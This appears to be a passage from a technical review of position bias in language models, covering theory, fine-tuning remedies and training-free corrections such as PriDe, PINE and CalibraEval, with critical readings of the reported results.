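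Liu and colleagues had seen something similar in Flan-UL2, a model that reads its input in both directions. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points on inputs within its training length of 2,048 tokens, but dipped in the middle on longer ones. A large advertised capacity is therefore a poor guide to position bias unless the model also trained on long inputs.

*Mixing Matters* (2026) compared several network designs on sets of ten documents and found that changing the prompt's layout could alter the position curve as much as changing the design. All the designs did better when the evidence was at the end, but their results differed when it was at the beginning. The work is exploratory, and the networks in its main comparisons differ in depth and other ways as well as in design.

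### How early tokens gain influence

Theories of position bias start from attention, the step that mixes information between tokens in a transformer, the network design behind most language models. In each layer, attention turns every token's representation into a weighted average over a set of tokens. A causal mask limits that set to the token itself and those before it, so that the model can't use the text it has to predict.

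Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the first token's representation still contains only the first token, the second's is an equal mixture of the first two, and the third's is an equal mixture of all three. In the second layer, the third token therefore receives information about the first both directly and through the second.

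The table shows each token's share of the third token's representation across three layers. The right-hand columns add residual connections, which carry a token's old representation past the attention step and are given half the weight here.

| Layers | First | Second | Third | First, with residual | Second, with residual | Third, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
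| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% | 45% | 25% | 30% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift towards the first token happens even when attention is uneven and depends on content. Let *P*(*j*) be the share of token *j* in a later token's representation after *t* + 1 layers without residual connections. For every token after the first,

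*P*(*j*) ≤ *C* (1 − (*j* − 1)ε)^*t*

where *C* and ε are constants between 0 and 1. As *t* grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, which leaves the whole representation to the first token.

The proof assumes that the weights that produce the attention scores stay within a fixed bound in every layer, and that the product of the matrices that transform the content does too. Every permitted attention weight is therefore at least some positive ε. Each layer then passes at least that much influence on to earlier tokens, while the first token never passes any on because it can attend only to itself.

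The theorem establishes the direction of the drift but not its strength in a real model. It applies to a network with one attention head per layer and no residual connections, and the first token dominates completely only in the limit of infinite depth. If the smallest attention weight were one in a million, the bound for the 1,500th token would still be about 0.89 after 80 layers, too loose to rule out much.

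Two papers from 2026 include residual connections in the analysis. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that with these connections the takeover is no longer inevitable and depends on how much mixing the attention layers do in total. Its estimates of each token's influence were close to measurements in 30 combinations of models and datasets. Their average error was about 85% lower than that of estimates that left out the residual connections or gave them a fixed weight.

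*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reports that influence is already U-shaped in untrained versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2. The causal mask increases the influence of the beginning, and the residual connections increase the influence of the end, as in the second row of the table. Ordinary pre-training doesn't remove the dip in the middle, but the paper doesn't claim that other interventions would fail.

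This is good evidence of a built-in bias, but it explains only part of the document results. The peak at the end covers only the final token. In Liu and colleagues' prompts, the final tokens come after the last passage, so something else must make a model more accurate on that passage. High influence also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since an untrained network can't answer questions about any part of its prompt.

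### How position encodings pull the other way

Most models also have a position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. The decay mask, the simplest kind to analyse, lowers an attention score in proportion to distance. Within one layer, the weight of a token *x* places back then falls roughly as e^(−*mx*), where *m* sets the strength of the decay.

Over several layers, distant tokens regain some ground. Information can travel through tokens in between, and a token further back has more possible routes. Wu and colleagues counted the routes and proved that, up to constant factors, a token's total share after *t* + 1 layers is

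[(*t* + *x*)! / (*t*! *x*!)] × e^(−*mx*)

The first factor is the number of routes, which grows with distance, and the second is the decay. Their product peaks about *t* / (e^*m* − 1) tokens back. If *t* is 40, the peak is about 380 tokens back with a decay strength of 0.1 and about 4,000 tokens back with a strength of 0.01. In a 3,000-token prompt, the stronger decay would favour fairly recent text and the weaker one would favour the beginning. Adding layers moves the peak further back.

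Rotary position encoding (RoPE), a popular alternative, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with the token's position, so distant vectors match less well. Wu and colleagues proved a similar formula for RoPE under narrower conditions. They consider the parts of the vectors that rotate slowly, which earlier work suggests models rely on most, and they require the rotation over the whole prompt to stay within about half a turn. RoPE's decay is much gentler than a decay mask's, and adding layers again favours earlier tokens.

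The 2023 results fit this loosely. MPT-30B-Instruct, which has a decay mask, did best with the answer in the last passage, while LongChat-13B, which has RoPE, did best with it in the first. But the two models differ in many other ways.

In both formulas, influence is greatest at one distance and falls off on either side of it. This is the opposite of a U-shaped curve, so neither formula predicts that models neglect the middle of a document. Wu and colleagues had to change the training data to get the U-shaped curve in their own experiments.

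### What the training data adds

Those experiments used small attention-only networks that had to look up the label of an item in a list of eight. When the right item was equally likely to be at any position, the trained networks favoured the first position, and this bias was stronger in networks with more layers. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the right item in the training data was always either first or last, and only in networks with a position encoding.

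Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, obtained the curve with data that gave the beginning no special role. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama 3.2 model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and the other was to repeat only the last one to seven words.

Models trained on the first task recalled nearly everything but tended to begin at the start of the list. Those trained on the second recalled words better the closer the words were to the end. When the researchers combined the tasks, the GPT-2 models recalled both ends of the full list better than the middle. The same pattern appeared on a more text-like task, where the models had to continue a sequence from the list.

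The preference for the end is expected, because the second task rewards it. The preference for the beginning seems to come from reading in one direction. A recurrent network, an older design that also processes a sequence in order, showed the same preference, but T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not.

In the transformers, the preference also depended on attention sinks, which are early tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers where the first token had this role. Recall of the full list got worse, most of all at the beginning, while recall of the last few words did not change significantly. Disrupting whole layers is a crude method, and some of the contrast may arise because 64 words are harder to recall than seven. But disrupting attention to other tokens did only local damage, which supports their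 interpretation.

They conclude that neglect of the middle is an optimal adaptation to a mixture of demands. But their own Llama model learned both tasks and still recalled almost the whole list, so a model with enough capacity can handle the mixture without neglecting the middle.

The architecture thus biases a model towards the beginning of its input, and the training data can strengthen, offset or move that bias. How much each contributes in a commercial model is unknown. Wu and colleagues note that it is not well understood where ordinary text puts the information a reader needs later.

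### How fine-tuning can plant a bias

If data can change position bias, careless fine-tuning can create it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer questions about reports, and the answer is nearly always in the opening paragraph. Training rewards only the right output, so a model that ignores the rest of the report does almost as well in training as one that uses all of it, but it fails when the answer is further down.

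Wu and colleagues produced this effect under controlled conditions, though they trained their networks from scratch. When the right item was always in the same position, whether first, middle or last, networks with a position encoding learned to favour that position. Networks with only a causal mask could learn to favour the beginning but not the end.

*Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models* (2024) counters the shortcut with responses from the model itself. A pre-trained model has not yet seen the lopsided task data, so its own responses depend less on the favoured place. The method has three steps:

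1. The pre-trained model writes responses to the task's prompts, without any examples of the wanted output.
2. A filter compares these responses with the target responses and removes the poor ones.
3. Fine-tuning then pursues two objectives together. The target responses teach the task, and the model's own filtered responses hold back the position bias.

The method needs neither a list of known biases nor a balanced dataset. Its weakness is that the model's own responses, though less biased, still have some bias. Liu and colleagues found a gap of nearly 10 points between the best and worst positions in MPT-30B before any instruction tuning, and a method that copies such a model's responses would tend to preserve that part of the bias.

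General instruction tuning does not seem to cause the document bias. In the same comparison, it reduced MPT-30B's gap to about 4 points. In Llama 2, tuning for chat cut the 13-billion-parameter model's gap from 20 points to 10 and made little difference to the 70-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model favoured the end before and after tuning.

### Training on reordered documents

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune on data in which the right document appears in every position across the examples. In *Position-Aware Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning Approach for Reducing Positional Bias in LLMs*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) first tested whether a better prompt would be enough. They asked Vicuna-13B and LongChat-13B to pick from a list of candidates the product that a shopper bought next.

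Vicuna was right 93.1% of the time when the correct product came first, 20.7% when it came fifth and 1.9% when it came seventeenth. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the position bias worse, and accuracy at fifth place fell to 1.4%. Telling the model to sort the candidates into groups and choose in stages lowered its accuracy at first place to 17.9%, and it was then most accurate when the correct product came thirteenth.

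Their training method has two parts. They reorder each candidate list many times, so that every candidate appears in every position, and fine-tune on all the orderings. They also add a small trainable module that turns each candidate's position into extra input vectors, while the original weights stay frozen. The idea is that the model can learn to ignore position only if it has a clear signal of which position each candidate occupies, because it needs that signal to correct for the position's effect.

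Zhang and colleagues report that the method reduced variation between positions by over 56% on product recommendation and on predicting which papers cite each other. They measure variation as the standard deviation of accuracy divided by its mean, so the score also falls when training raises accuracy by the same amount at every position. A 56% reduction can still leave a lot of bias. Untrained Vicuna scores about 1.4 across the six positions reported, and reducing that by 56% would leave about 0.6. A model would get that score if, for example, it were right 80% of the time at half the positions and 20% at the other half.

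*Never Lost in the Middle* (2023), another early proposal, applies the same principle to long-context question answering through position-agnostic decompositional training. As the name indicates, this training breaks the task into steps and does not tie the evidence to any one position.

### Distilling from good positions to bad ones

Training on reordered data teaches a model to give the right answer wherever the relevant information appears. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pos2Distill, which instead trains the model to respond to information in any position as it already does when that information is in the best position. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to imitate another model's output, or its own output under better conditions.

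One of their examples shows why this might work. They asked a model which orca was the first in captivity and placed the document containing the answer in each of 20 positions. The model correctly answered "Wanda" when the document was in one of the first four positions, and "Moby Doll" when it was in any later one. The two responses begin with the same words and diverge at a single token. When the researchers corrected that token by hand, the model completed the right answer. Because the bias in such retrieval tasks is concentrated in a few decisive tokens, the training signal can be concentrated on those tokens.

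The method first records the model's response *R* when the right document comes first. It then moves the document to another place *i* and trains the model to reduce

KL( *P*₀(*R* | document first) ‖ *P*(*R* | document at *i*) )

Here *P*₀ is the original model, kept fixed, and *P* is the model in training. KL measures how far the second set of token probabilities is from the first. Places where the two differ most get extra weight. A further "anchoring" term keeps the model's behaviour at the first place close to what it was. Training used only about 300 questions, each with the document in four randomly chosen places.

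The researchers added these parts one at a time to Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and tested it on questions like those in the 2023 experiment, with 20 documents. The table shows accuracy in per cent for each position of the right document, and the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions.

| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 16.7 |
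| Copying the text of the good responses | 61.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 | 3.2 |
| Matching their probabilities | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 | 5.9 |
| The same, with weights for hard places | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 3.3 |
| The same, with anchoring | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 2.6 |

Training the model to copy the good responses cut the accuracy gap between positions by four fifths, but mostly by lowering accuracy at the model's best position, and average accuracy fell. The full method raised average accuracy by 7.2 points and narrowed the gap mostly by improving accuracy at the other positions.

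Even the full method lowered the score by 3.7 points when the right document came first, which matters when a search engine usually ranks that document first. The trained model gains about 9.9 points when the document is elsewhere, so on these figures training raises the average score unless the right document comes first more than about 73% of the time.

Larger models gained less because they started with less bias. On the same type of question with 30 documents, the gap fell from 8.1 to 3.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B and from 7.0 to 3.8 for Qwen2.5-32B, and average accuracy rose by a little over three points for both. Wang and colleagues also report a fall from 7.2 to 2.6 for the 32B model on a second question set. That figure is less reliable because the scores they list for the two models before training are identical at six of the seven positions, which looks like a copying error.

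The benefit extended to inputs somewhat longer than those in training. Training Mistral-7B on 20-document inputs reduced its gap on 50-document inputs (about 8,000 tokens) from 17.8 points to 3.0 and raised its average from 63.1% to 67.2%. The longest inputs tested were about 14,000 tokens, so these tests don't show whether the benefit holds at the lengths where current models differ most.

### When the answer needs two documents

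Questions that require combining facts from two documents need a different version of the method, because moving the documents changes the model's whole line of reasoning, not just a few tokens. The best arrangement also differs. Wang and colleagues put the two documents next to each other at the end of the list, recorded the model's reasoning, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce it when the documents were in other places.

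Training on 500 questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two-step questions from 26.8–38.4%, depending on the arrangement, to 46.5–51.3%. The gap between the best and worst arrangements fell from 11.6 points to 4.8. Much of the rise in accuracy probably has little to do with position, because LongFaith, a rival training method that does not target position, also raised accuracy, to 41.7–51.0%. LongFaith left a gap of 9.3 points.

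On Llama-3.1-8B, LongFaith's gap was 5.9 points and the untrained model's was 4.4. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that ordinary training can worsen the bias. However, the untrained model was right only about 14% of the time, so it had little accuracy to lose in any position. Relative to average accuracy, LongFaith's gap was considerably smaller than the untrained model's.

### Training on longer and more varied texts

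More recent work tries to prevent the bias through general long-document training data. *LongCrafter* (2026) generates varied long-document exercises from graphs that link pieces of evidence. After training on them, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B almost always found the right document among 20, in all five positions tested. The same models trained on other synthetic data did worse as the document moved later, with accuracy falling to about 71% for Llama trained on LongFaith's data and 40% for Qwen trained on LongReward. The choice of long-document training data can therefore strongly affect how much accuracy depends on position.

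Continued pre-training, in which a developer trains a finished base model on more raw text, also helps with longer prompts. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, as it was trained this way on long texts. In prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model at first gave the correct answer a much lower probability when the relevant text lay between 30% and 80% of the way through. The difference shrank substantially during training. This result concerns probabilities rather than accuracy, but the prompts were several times longer than any in the Pos2Distill tests.

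Methods such as PINE and set-based prompting treat the documents equally by changing the attention calculation instead of training the model. Among the training methods, Pos2Distill has the most detailed evidence, with results for each position, several model sizes and a test of each component. It makes the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter models much more even across positions and usually higher on average, but somewhat lower when the right document was already in the best position.

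## Corrections that leave the model's training alone

A researcher can correct position bias and token bias without further training by combining the model's answers across several orders of the options, adjusting its probabilities, or changing how the network processes the prompt. Fine-tuning should be compared with these corrections, because it is hardly worth the trouble if the original model does just as well with a correction that takes little compute.

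### Averaging over orders

The most direct correction is to ask the same question in several orders and average the probabilities that each option's content receives:

score(*o*) = (1/*m*) Σ_π *P*(*o* | π)

Here *m* is the number of orders, and the option with the highest score is the answer. Over all possible orders, each option's content appears equally often under each label and in each place, so a preference for "A" or for the last place helps every option equally. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the option's average is 0.65, so it wins whichever order the test uses.

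The drawback is that *n* options require *n*! runs. Zheng and colleagues cut this to *n* runs by using only rotations of the options. Rotation gives a weaker guarantee, because the 24 orders of four options form six separate sets of rotations, and each set can give a different average. In practice, other sets of four orders that also pair each option's content with each label once gave similar results.

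Across their 20 models, rotation lowered average RStd on MMLU by 8.7 points, from 12.4, and raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on ARC and 7.9 on CommonsenseQA. When a model only slightly favors the right content, its bias can decide the answer in a single run. Averaging over the runs removes that influence. Zheng and colleagues point out that using several runs is also somewhat like combining different models.

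Guda and colleagues made averaging cheaper. They call their method majority voting, though it averages probabilities instead of counting votes. A model's calculations for the question don't depend on the options that follow, so their software processes the question once, stores the results and repeats only the options. With *Q* tokens in the question, *O* in the options and *k* orders, the share of tokens saved is

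(*k* − 1)*Q* / [*k*(*Q* + *O*)]

For a 60-token question with options totalling 40 tokens, asked in 24 orders, the method reduces the total from 2,400 tokens to 1,020, which is still about ten times as many as asking once. In their tests, it cut token use by 36% to 55% and running time by 84% to 95%.

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after averaging. TeleQnA contains telecommunications questions, and QASC contains school science questions with eight options each.

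| Model | TeleQnA | MedMCQA | ARC | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6 → 57.1 | 47.9 → 48.7 | 80.4 → 83.9 | 73.7 → 94.7 |
| Phi-2 | 25.7 → 32.8 | 35.9 → 36.9 | 55.2 → 45.5 | 63.0 → 93.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.4 → 51.6 | 37.0 → 38.4 | 51.8 → 53.7 | 48.9 → 83.7 |

The huge gains on QASC are doubtful because the same paper elsewhere reports starting accuracies of 89.5% for Qwen and 15.8% for Phi-2.

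Averaging can also do harm, as it did for Phi-2, which lost almost ten points on ARC. This can happen when a model picks right answers with low probability and wrong ones with high probability. Suppose the right option competes with a single rival and has probabilities of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 in four orderings of the options. It wins in three of them, but its average is only 0.44, so averaging selects the rival. It is not known whether this happened to Phi-2.

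### PriDe: dividing out the bias

Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe to remove selection bias for little more than the cost of one run. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a label *d* is the product of two parts:

*P*(*d* | π) = prior(*d*) × belief(content at *d*) / *Z*

The prior is the model's preference for the label regardless of the content, and the belief is its confidence in the content regardless of the label. *Z* rescales the probabilities so they add to 1. In an ordinary prompt, the prior includes position bias as well as token bias.

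Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log *P*(*d* | π) = log prior(*d*) + log belief(content at *d*) − log *Z*

The next step is to average this over the *n* rotations. Each content appears under each label once, so the average of the belief term is the same for every label. So is the average of log *Z*. Only the prior still differs between labels, which gives

prior(*d*) ∝ exp[(1/*n*) Σ_π log *P*(*d* | π)]

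In words, the prior is the geometric mean of the label's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The calculation needs no answer key.

Suppose a model chooses between X and Y. It gives "A" a probability of 0.8 when X has the label A, and 0.6 when X has the label B. It therefore picks X in the first case and Y in the second.

| | "A" | "B" |
|---|---|---|
| X has the label A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| X has the label B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
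| Geometric mean | 0.69 | 0.28 |

The prior odds are 0.69 to 0.28, or about 2.45 to 1 in favour of "A". In the first order, the odds for X are 4 to 1, and dividing by 2.45 gives 1.63 to 1. In the second order, the odds for X are 0.4 to 0.6, and multiplying by 2.45 also gives 1.63 to 1. The corrected probability of X is about 0.62 in both orders.

With two options and two orders, the equation always fits exactly, so this agreement doesn't test the assumption. PriDe does test it when it applies a prior estimated from some questions to others. It runs every rotation on a small random sample, typically 5% of the questions, and averages their priors. It then asks each remaining question once and divides the probabilities by that average. With four options, this takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 runs per question.

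Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 on a new question, which is odds of 2.33 to 1. Dividing by 2.45 lowers the odds to 0.95 to 1, which changes the answer to "B". But if the model's preference for the label "A" on this question is only 1.5 to 1, the model also favored A for its content, and the correction has made the answer worse.

PriDe's independence assumption is that the order of the options doesn't change the model's belief about their content, and that the prior doesn't depend on which content has which label. Using an average prior also assumes that the preference is similar from question to question. Both assumptions can fail. In Yin and colleagues' tests, for example, the order effect depended on the quality of the options. When opposite preferences cancel in the average, PriDe doesn't correct them. Zheng and colleagues also found a slight loss of accuracy when the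 prior came from a very different subject, and they advise re-estimating it in such cases.

The table gives the average changes on ARC for their 20 models, in percentage points.

| Method | Runs per question | Change in RStd | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% of questions rotated | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| PriDe, 40% rotated | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| PriDe, 80% rotated | 3.4 | −8.5 | +4.9 |
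| Rotation on every question | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 |

PriDe achieves about two thirds of the reduction in RStd with a small fraction of the extra computation, but it improves accuracy much less. Most of its accuracy gain at the higher settings comes from the rotated questions, whose answers PriDe takes from order averaging. If those questions gain 5.7 points, the results imply a gain of only about one point on the questions where PriDe divides out the prior.

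On MMLU, PriDe changed 11.8% of Llama-30B's answers. Of these changes, 31.4% corrected a wrong answer, 25.2% changed a right answer to a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. PriDe can also increase bias in a model that had little to begin with. Llama-2-70B's RStd rose from 4.1 to 5.7 on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC.

PriDe also does not make individual answers stable. Guda and colleagues found that it raised Qwen2.5-3B's PBM on ARC from 0.027 to 0.163, while accuracy stayed at 80.4%. They report an average accuracy gain of 42% across their models and tests, but the individual scores they list imply a gain of only about 4%, most of it from Llama-3.2-3B on QASC.

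### Calibrating judges

For judges that compare two responses, *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns a curve *g* that turns the judge's probability for "A" into a corrected one, instead of assuming that bias multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls.

To fit the curve, they show the judge each pair of responses in three prompts. Let *s*₀ be the probability of "A" in the ordinary prompt. Let *s*₁ be its probability when the responses change places but keep their labels, and *s*₂ its probability when they change places under fixed labels. A judge without bias would give "A" the same probability in the first two prompts and the opposite probability in the third. The method therefore minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

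[*g*(*s*₀) + *g*(*s*₂) − 1]² + [*g*(*s*₀) − *g*(*s*₁)]² − λ[*g*(*s*₀) − *g*(*s*₂)]²

The last term rewards clear preferences. Without it, a curve that always gave 0.5 would be a perfect solution. Fitting the curve requires no labeled answers, and each new pair then takes a single run.

The table shows how well the judges' verdicts agreed when the responses or labels changed places, measured by Fleiss's kappa and averaged over three datasets. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 100 is perfect agreement.

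| Judge | No correction | Instruction to avoid bias | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.2 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 15.9 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

CalibraEval did best for every judge, but the weaker judges remained very inconsistent. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, ChatGPT's RStd fell from 16.8 to 5.5 and its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.1%, but its kappa rose only from 20 to 32.

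A rising curve can change a verdict only by moving the probability above which "A" wins. PriDe also moves this threshold. With prior odds of 2.45 to 1 in favour of "A", "A" needs a probability above 0.71 to win. Moving the threshold corrects a general preference for "A", but it can't help a judge that favours the first response in some pairs and the second in others, because two pairs with the same probability get the same correction.

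A ranking of many chatbots allows a different approach, which needs only the judges' verdicts. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a paper from September, estimate one order effect for each judge. In their model, the log-odds that judge *k* prefers chatbot *i* to chatbot *j* are

*s*ₖᵢ − *s*ₖⱼ + *a* *b*ₖ

where *s* is the judge's score for each chatbot and *b*ₖ is its order effect. The sign *a* is +1 if chatbot *i*'s response comes first and −1 if it comes second.

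Cai and colleagues prove when the data can separate *b* from the scores. Comparing one pair in both orders is enough, provided that the comparisons link all the chatbots. A triangle of comparisons also works without any swaps. If X comes before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves 3*b*. But if a developer compares only old models with new ones and always puts the old ones first, no amount of data can separate a preference for the first place from a difference in quality.

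They also show that averaging each pair's probabilities over the two orders distorts the scores. Suppose a judge has an order effect of 2 in log-odds. If the true gap between two chatbots is 1, the probabilities in the two orders are 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61, or 0.45 in log-odds. If the true gap is 2, the average is 1.05 in log-odds. The better chatbot still wins each pair, but doubling the true gap more than doubles the averaged one, so no single set of scores fits all the averages.

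Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. They selected five judges that were sensitive to order and kept the responses in one fixed order for 95% of the comparisons. A ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while DIAL's ranking stayed stable. It remained stable even after they added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position. DIAL also uses a small number of human verdicts to bring the ranking closer to human preferences. Its main weakness as a correction for position bias is that it gives each judge a single order effect, so it can't represent a position preference that changes with the quality of the responses.

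### Hiding the order from the network

Other methods change the network's calculations so that the order of the options can't affect the output. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) does this with set-based prompting, which makes every option start from the same position number. It also changes the attention mask so that the tokens of one option can't attend to those of another. The text after the options can attend to all of them, but it has no information about their order.

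McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that the output is then the same for every order. The guarantee covers only position, so they removed the letters, put each option in quotation marks and compared the probabilities of the answer texts. Numbering the options improved accuracy but removed the guarantee, because numbers imply an order.

They compared the method with all 24 orders of the options on MMLU. With it, the Llama 2 models scored within or above the middle half of their results for ordinary prompts. Llama 3 did only about as well as it did with the options in their worst order. One likely reason is that the model never saw such inputs in training, which fine-tuning might fix. Another likely reason is that the model can't compare the options while it processes them.

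In a test where one of ten documents contained the answer, the model did best when the documents were split into a few parallel groups. Treating all ten as an unordered set removes more of the order effect but makes the input less like ordinary text.

PINE, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, lets the documents or responses attend to one another in both directions. For each document, the network calculates how relevant the others are, based only on content. It then assigns new positions, with the current document last and the most relevant of the others closest to it. The original order therefore has no effect on the output.

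PINE scored 66.7% on RewardBench with Llama-3-8B as the judge, compared with 61.7% for Parallel Context Windows, an earlier method that makes essentially the same two changes as set-based prompting. This suggests that a judge does much better when it can compare the responses as it processes them.

Wang and colleagues report that PINE improves most models' scores on RewardBench's reasoning questions by 8 to 10 points, but these gains look inflated. Their baseline is ordinary judging with the responses in random order. The baseline score should be about halfway between the score with the right response first and the score with it second, but it is often much lower.

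| Judge | Right response first | Right response second | Midpoint | Reported random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Compared with the midpoint, Llama-3-8B gained almost nothing and Qwen1.5-72B lost about seven points, but Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B still improved clearly. Across all of RewardBench, the changes from the midpoint ranged from −2.8 to +5.2 points. When Llama-3-70B had to find an answer among documents, PINE raised its average accuracy by 1.2 points with 10 documents and lowered it by 2.0 with 20.

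Bias node pruning edits the model's weights without training. It looks for a direction in the network's final layer that carries the bias, then removes the output weights that interact most with it. Guda and colleagues, who tested it, warn that the removal is irreversible and may harm other tasks.

In tests by Guda and colleagues, pruning changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2 by less than one point and slightly raised their PBM on every test. Llama-3.2-3B benefited more. On ARC, its fluctuation rate fell from 51.7% to 32.8% and its accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.9%. Guda and colleagues report an average fall in PBM of 12%, but in their detailed figures it rose in nine of the twelve combinations of model and test.

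### What fine-tuning has to beat

| Method | Cost, with one ordinary run as 1 | Access needed | Same answer in every order? | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders averaged | *n*!, less with caching | Probabilities | Yes | Usually higher, once almost 10 points lower |
| Rotations averaged | *n* | Probabilities | Not guaranteed | +4.9 to +7.9 points on average |
| PriDe | About 1.15 | Probabilities | No | +1.2 to +1.7 points on average |
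| CalibraEval | 1 after fitting | Probabilities | No | +0.3 to +3.6 points for three judges |
| DIAL | 1, with some orders varied | Verdicts | No, it corrects rankings | More reliable rankings when orders are unbalanced |
| Set-based prompting | Slightly under 1 | Network's calculations | Yes, without labels | Close to the worst order for Llama 3 |
| PINE | About 2 for two responses, 8 for 20 documents | Network's calculations | Yes | −2.8 to +5.2 points on RewardBench |
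| Bias node pruning | 1 after pruning | Weights | No | Little change for two of three models |

Corrections that need the probabilities of the answer labels are hard to use with many commercial models. Zheng and colleagues had to estimate GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities by sampling 100 answers to each prompt. Models that reason before they answer pose a similar problem, because the label probabilities depend on the reasoning the model happens to write.

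Where probabilities are available, a fine-tuned model should be compared with both PriDe and rotation. The fine-tuned model answers in one run, so if it is no better than PriDe, the training has achieved little. Rotation is the harder test because it improved accuracy much more than PriDe did. With four options, rotation needs three extra runs per question. If a fine-tuned model matches rotation's accuracy and stability, and training uses as much compute as 300,000 runs, the compute saved equals the compute spent on training after 100,000 questions.

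## Supervised and label-free fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model to reduce position bias and token bias requires a target output that the model should produce regardless of the order of the options. Some methods take the target from an answer key or from a stronger model's verdicts. Others average the model's own answers over several orders, so they need no labelled data.

| Training method | What training moves the model towards | Answer key or outside verdicts? |
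|---|---|---|
| Reordered copies | The right answer in each order separately | Yes |
| Feedback on wrong pairs | The right label with the right content, and away from wrong pairs | Yes |
| Distilling averaged answers | The original model's average over all orders | No |
| Training on set-based inputs | The right option ahead of the wrong ones, without information about order | Yes |
| Variance reduction | The model's own current average over orders | No |

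### Reordered copies of labelled examples

The simplest method is to add a copy of each training example with the options reordered and the answer changed to match. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) used this method in *JudgeLM* to train models that judge answers. They collected 105,000 questions, sampled two answers to each, mostly from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score both answers and give its reasons. They kept 5,000 questions for testing and fine-tuned Vicuna chatbots with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to reproduce GPT-4's judgments.

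Their version of the method, swap augmentation, swaps the two answers in a training example along with their scores. If GPT-4 gave the first answer 8 and the second 5, the swapped copy has target scores of 5 and 8. The table shows the 7B judge's results in per cent.

| Training | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first | Favoured the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 examples | 75.9 | 73.5 | 19.8 | 6.7 |
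| 3,500, with swap augmentation | 76.5 | 78.9 | 15.3 | 5.8 |
| 3,500, explanation before scores | 75.5 | 74.4 | 15.1 | 10.6 |
| 3,500, with a reference answer in every prompt | 80.2 | 81.2 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 examples | 78.9 | 78.3 | 17.3 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 examples | 83.7 | 82.6 | 12.3 | 5.1 |

Swap augmentation reduced contradictory verdicts from 26.6% of pairs to 21.1%, and most of the remaining ones still favoured the first answer. Training on 10,000 examples without swaps made the judge about as consistent and improved its agreement with GPT-4 more. Unlike a swapped copy, though, each new example needs a judgment from GPT-4. When the judge wrote its explanation before the scores, fewer contradictions favoured the first answer but more favoured the second, so it was barely more consistent.

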